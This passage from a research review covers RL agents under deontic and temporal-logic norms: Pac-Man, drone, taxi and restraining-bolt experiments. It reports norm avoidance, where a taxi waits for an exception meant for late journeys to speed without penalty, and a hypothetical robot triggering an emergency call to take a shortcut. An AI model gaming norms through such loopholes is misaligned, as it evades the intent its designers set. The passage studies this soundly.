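On the vegan norms, the two methods differ by 12 ghosts in 1,000 games, which could be chance. They differ more clearly in the vegetarian results, where Pac-Man with weak constraints ate one forbidden ghost instead of ten but lost 34 more games. Hatschka and colleagues think this is because their Pac-Man prioritizes avoiding eating the blue ghost over winning.

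The "weak vegan" norms can conflict:

1. Pac-Man must not eat the blue ghost.
2. He must not eat the orange ghost unless he has already eaten a ghost.
3. After eating a ghost, he must stop for one move.

The program gives the first norm priority over the other two. If Pac-Man is trapped between the ghosts, he should eat the orange one, and he should not stop afterwards if the blue ghost would then run into him. Pac-Man ate 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones in 1,000 games, which fits the first priority. The results do not show how often he obeyed the third norm. Hatschka and colleagues attribute the lower score to these stops, but 45 stops at one point each would lower the average by less than 0.05 points, and the actual gap from the vegan score is 13 points.

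Let b mean that Pac-Man eats the blue ghost, o that he eats the orange ghost, and s that he stops. In LTL, the three norms are G ¬b, G ¬o ∨ (¬o U b) and G((b ∨ o) → X s). The third is a contrary-to-duty obligation in practice, because the first ghost that Pac-Man eats always violates one of the other two norms. The conjunction of all three is equivalent to "never eat a ghost", so it loses the duty to stop after eating one. A ranked list of the three formulas keeps that duty.

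Applying a norm to each move also takes work. Pac-Man cannot directly choose not to eat a ghost, so the program has to use the ghosts' positions to forbid moves that might lead to eating one. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that even simple obligations can need many constraints. They consider temporal extensions of answer set programming more suitable for duties such as keeping a child dry, which may require preventing the child from going out before it rains.

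### Obligations derived from the best policy

People wrote the obligations in the Pac-Man experiments, but *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) derives them from the agent's rewards. In the paper's logic, an agent ought to bring about A if A holds under every policy that maximises the agent's expected utility. A can be a temporal formula with a bound on its probability, such as "with probability at least 0.75, never fly over the playground".

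To check an obligation, their algorithm computes the best policy, removes all other actions from the MDP and tests whether the formula holds in what remains. They tried it on a model of the Cartpole task with 50,000 states and over three million transitions. They list times for seven obligations, each of which took between 21 and 25 seconds to check. The formulas described the cart's position and the pole's angle, so the experiment tested speed, not ethical content.

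Their main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. The shortest route passes over a playground, and a drone following the reward-maximizing policy has a close to zero probability of avoiding it. By the definition above, the drone has no obligation to avoid the playground. The designers want it to have one, so they have to change the policy.

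While the probability of avoiding the playground is below 0.75, each small step changes the policy in the direction that raises this probability fastest. Once it reaches 0.75, the steps raise expected utility instead. Expected utility settled at almost 120, compared with 142 for the original policy. A method that averaged the two directions avoided the playground almost every time, but its expected utility ended below 110.

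Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also used the logic to check contrary-to-duty obligations. In one test, a high reward at a checkpoint gives the drone a duty to reach it in the next step with a probability of at least 0.7. If the drone slips north instead, it ought to return to its starting position with a probability of at least 0.6, so that it can try again. They forced the drone north and checked the second obligation from there. The rewards still determine which of the drone's options is best after the violation, much as Hansson looks for the best of the remaining worlds.

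However, the drone ought to go back only because the start lies on the way to the checkpoint. The hospital robot would have a duty to notify a nurse after an entry only if doing so earned a reward, so the designer would still have to decide how large that reward should be.

A lack of memory caused trouble in another test, where the drone could fly over the playground if it visited a checkpoint for a safety inspection. A policy that visited the checkpoint had an expected utility of less than 40, so avoiding the playground looked better. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain that the policy depended only on the drone's location, so it could not change after the inspection. If it could, visiting the checkpoint would be the better choice. The automaton usually built from a temporal formula provides this kind of memory.

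They also tested agents that did not know the rewards in advance, in 24 random grids where the agents were obliged to avoid coins. A filter blocked forbidden actions during training. Agents that learned only from rewards behaved well while the filter was on, but without it their average probability of avoiding the coins would have been below 0.2. As in Pac-Man, the agents had not learned to comply from having their actions filtered. When the obligation was also included in the learning updates, the probability rose but still levelled off below the threshold.

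### Improving a policy under a constraint

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from a policy that meets the constraint and try to improve it one state at a time. In each state, they choose the action with the highest expected utility among those that keep the probability of satisfying the formula above a threshold. They argue that the result always meets the constraint and that no permitted change to a single action can improve it.

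The published algorithm seems to have a gap, because it checks the probability from the state where the action changes, although the constraint applies from the start. Suppose the hospital robot must deliver with a probability of at least 50% and has a 50% chance of getting stuck in a lift. Beyond the lift, a slow route always succeeds and a fast one succeeds 60% of the time. The slow route meets the constraint exactly. The algorithm would accept the fast route because 60% is above 50%, but the overall probability would fall to 30%. Rechecking the probability from the start after each change would prevent this.

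The experiments used one MDP with four states and one with six. In the larger one, the algorithm stopped at a policy with a value of 26, although the best permitted policy had a value of 79. Occasional random changes helped it escape from such policies. But under a second constraint that combined reaching a goal with avoiding a hazard, it found the optimum in only 42 of 100 runs, even with the best setting.

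Makarova and Abbas attribute the obligation to a second reward that the designer never writes down. The algorithm needs only the temporal formula and its threshold. It uses neither that reward nor any deontic operator, and it does not address conflicts between norms.

### A taxi that waits until speeding is allowed

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) combines learning with arguments from several stakeholders. The designer supplies the basic norms, and an algorithm called ARIA searches records of past behaviour for exceptions to them. ARIA represents these exceptions as a graph in which arguments attack the norm or one another.

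For example, a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company argues that taxis may stop for passengers. This exception fails if the taxi is off duty or, according to the police, if a parking space is nearby. To decide whether the norm applies, the program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever these arguments attack, and repeats the process. When two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can settle the conflict.

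The program judges the state that an action leads to and gives the agent −1 for each violation. As in Neufeld's method, the agent estimates future violations and rewards separately and minimises violations first. After training, the agent no longer needs the stakeholders' arguments, so a company can keep them private. The calculation took about 6 milliseconds for a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks.

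Alcaraz tested the agent on a 10 × 10 grid where a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a building. The taxi must not drive on the pavement, speed, or stop on the road, though the last two rules have exceptions. After two million training steps, the taxi committed no violations when it followed its learned policy, and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. It missed the other two points because it could not determine exactly when morning would end.

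In a second version, waiting before the pickup carried no penalty. The taxi earned the maximum of 140.5 points without a violation by waiting until evening, when an exception for late journeys allowed it to drive fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, and defines and tests countermeasures in a separate set of small MDPs. Waiting for permission is fine at a red light, but it becomes a problem when the agent exploits an exception meant for another purpose or brings about the exception itself. For example, a hospital robot that could trigger an emergency call could use one to take a shortcut through the quiet ward at any time. The formula G(w → e) has the same loophole, so replacing defeasible rules with LTL would not help.

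In another test, Alcaraz let the taxi tolerate one expected violation, and it cut across the pavement for a higher reward. The experiments compare only these strict and tolerant versions of the agent. Alcaraz tested ARIA separately, on standard classification datasets, and specified the taxi's arguments directly, so these tests do not show whether an agent can learn to comply with exceptions that ARIA has extracted from data.

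### Restraining bolts

In 2019, Giuseppe De Giacomo and co-authors proposed a way to add temporal-logic norms to an existing learner. They called it a restraining bolt, after a device that controls robots in *Star Wars*. The bolt has its own sensors and a list of formulas in LTLf or a richer logic, LDLf, each with a reward. It gives the learner a formula's reward whenever the history so far satisfies that formula. The learner needs only the current states of the automata that track the formulas, not the bolt's sensor readings.

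In the hospital example, a bolt could check three formulas at the end of each shift and give rewards of 10 for F d, 4 for G ¬w and 1 for G(w → F n). The traces t1 to t5 would then earn 15, 11, 10, 5 and 0. The duty to notify a nurse still applies after a violation because it has its own reward. A single formula loses that duty, and Neufeld's uniform penalty can lose it too. But the rewards also set exchange rates between the norms, and a new permission may require a new formula and more training.

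### Would LTL have done as well?

None of the experiments described here compares a deontic method with a carefully written LTL specification of the same norms. Neufeld argues that people make mistakes when they translate complex norms into LTL by hand, and that LTL suits simple safety constraints better than legal or ethical norms. This is plausible, but the Pac-Man experiment does not test it, because its norms reduce to "never eat a ghost", a simple safety constraint.

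Most of the taxi's norms are also easy to translate. The rule against stopping becomes:

G((stopped ∧ on the road) → (taxi ∧ on duty ∧ ¬parking nearby))

This formula gives the same verdict as the graph in every state. If the learner receives the same penalty whenever the formula fails, its training signal is the same too, so its scores and violation counts would not differ systematically. Such results can show that an agent learns to comply, but not that a deontic logic expresses the norms better than LTL.

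The likely benefit of defeasible rules is that they make norms easier to write and revise. To test this, researchers could give two groups the same legal text, have one write defeasible rules and the other LTL formulas, and then change the law. They could count each group's mistakes and time its revisions. They would need a text that the methods' designers had not written, since these studies mostly used short norms that their researchers had chosen themselves.

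Either approach could be faster. An automaton only has to look up its next state at each step, whereas the original supervisor runs a theorem prover. But the automaton for a large set of norms may be too big to build, while the prover's running time grows only linearly with the number of rules. Games with a handful of norms are too small to show whether the prover's running time or the automaton's size matters more.
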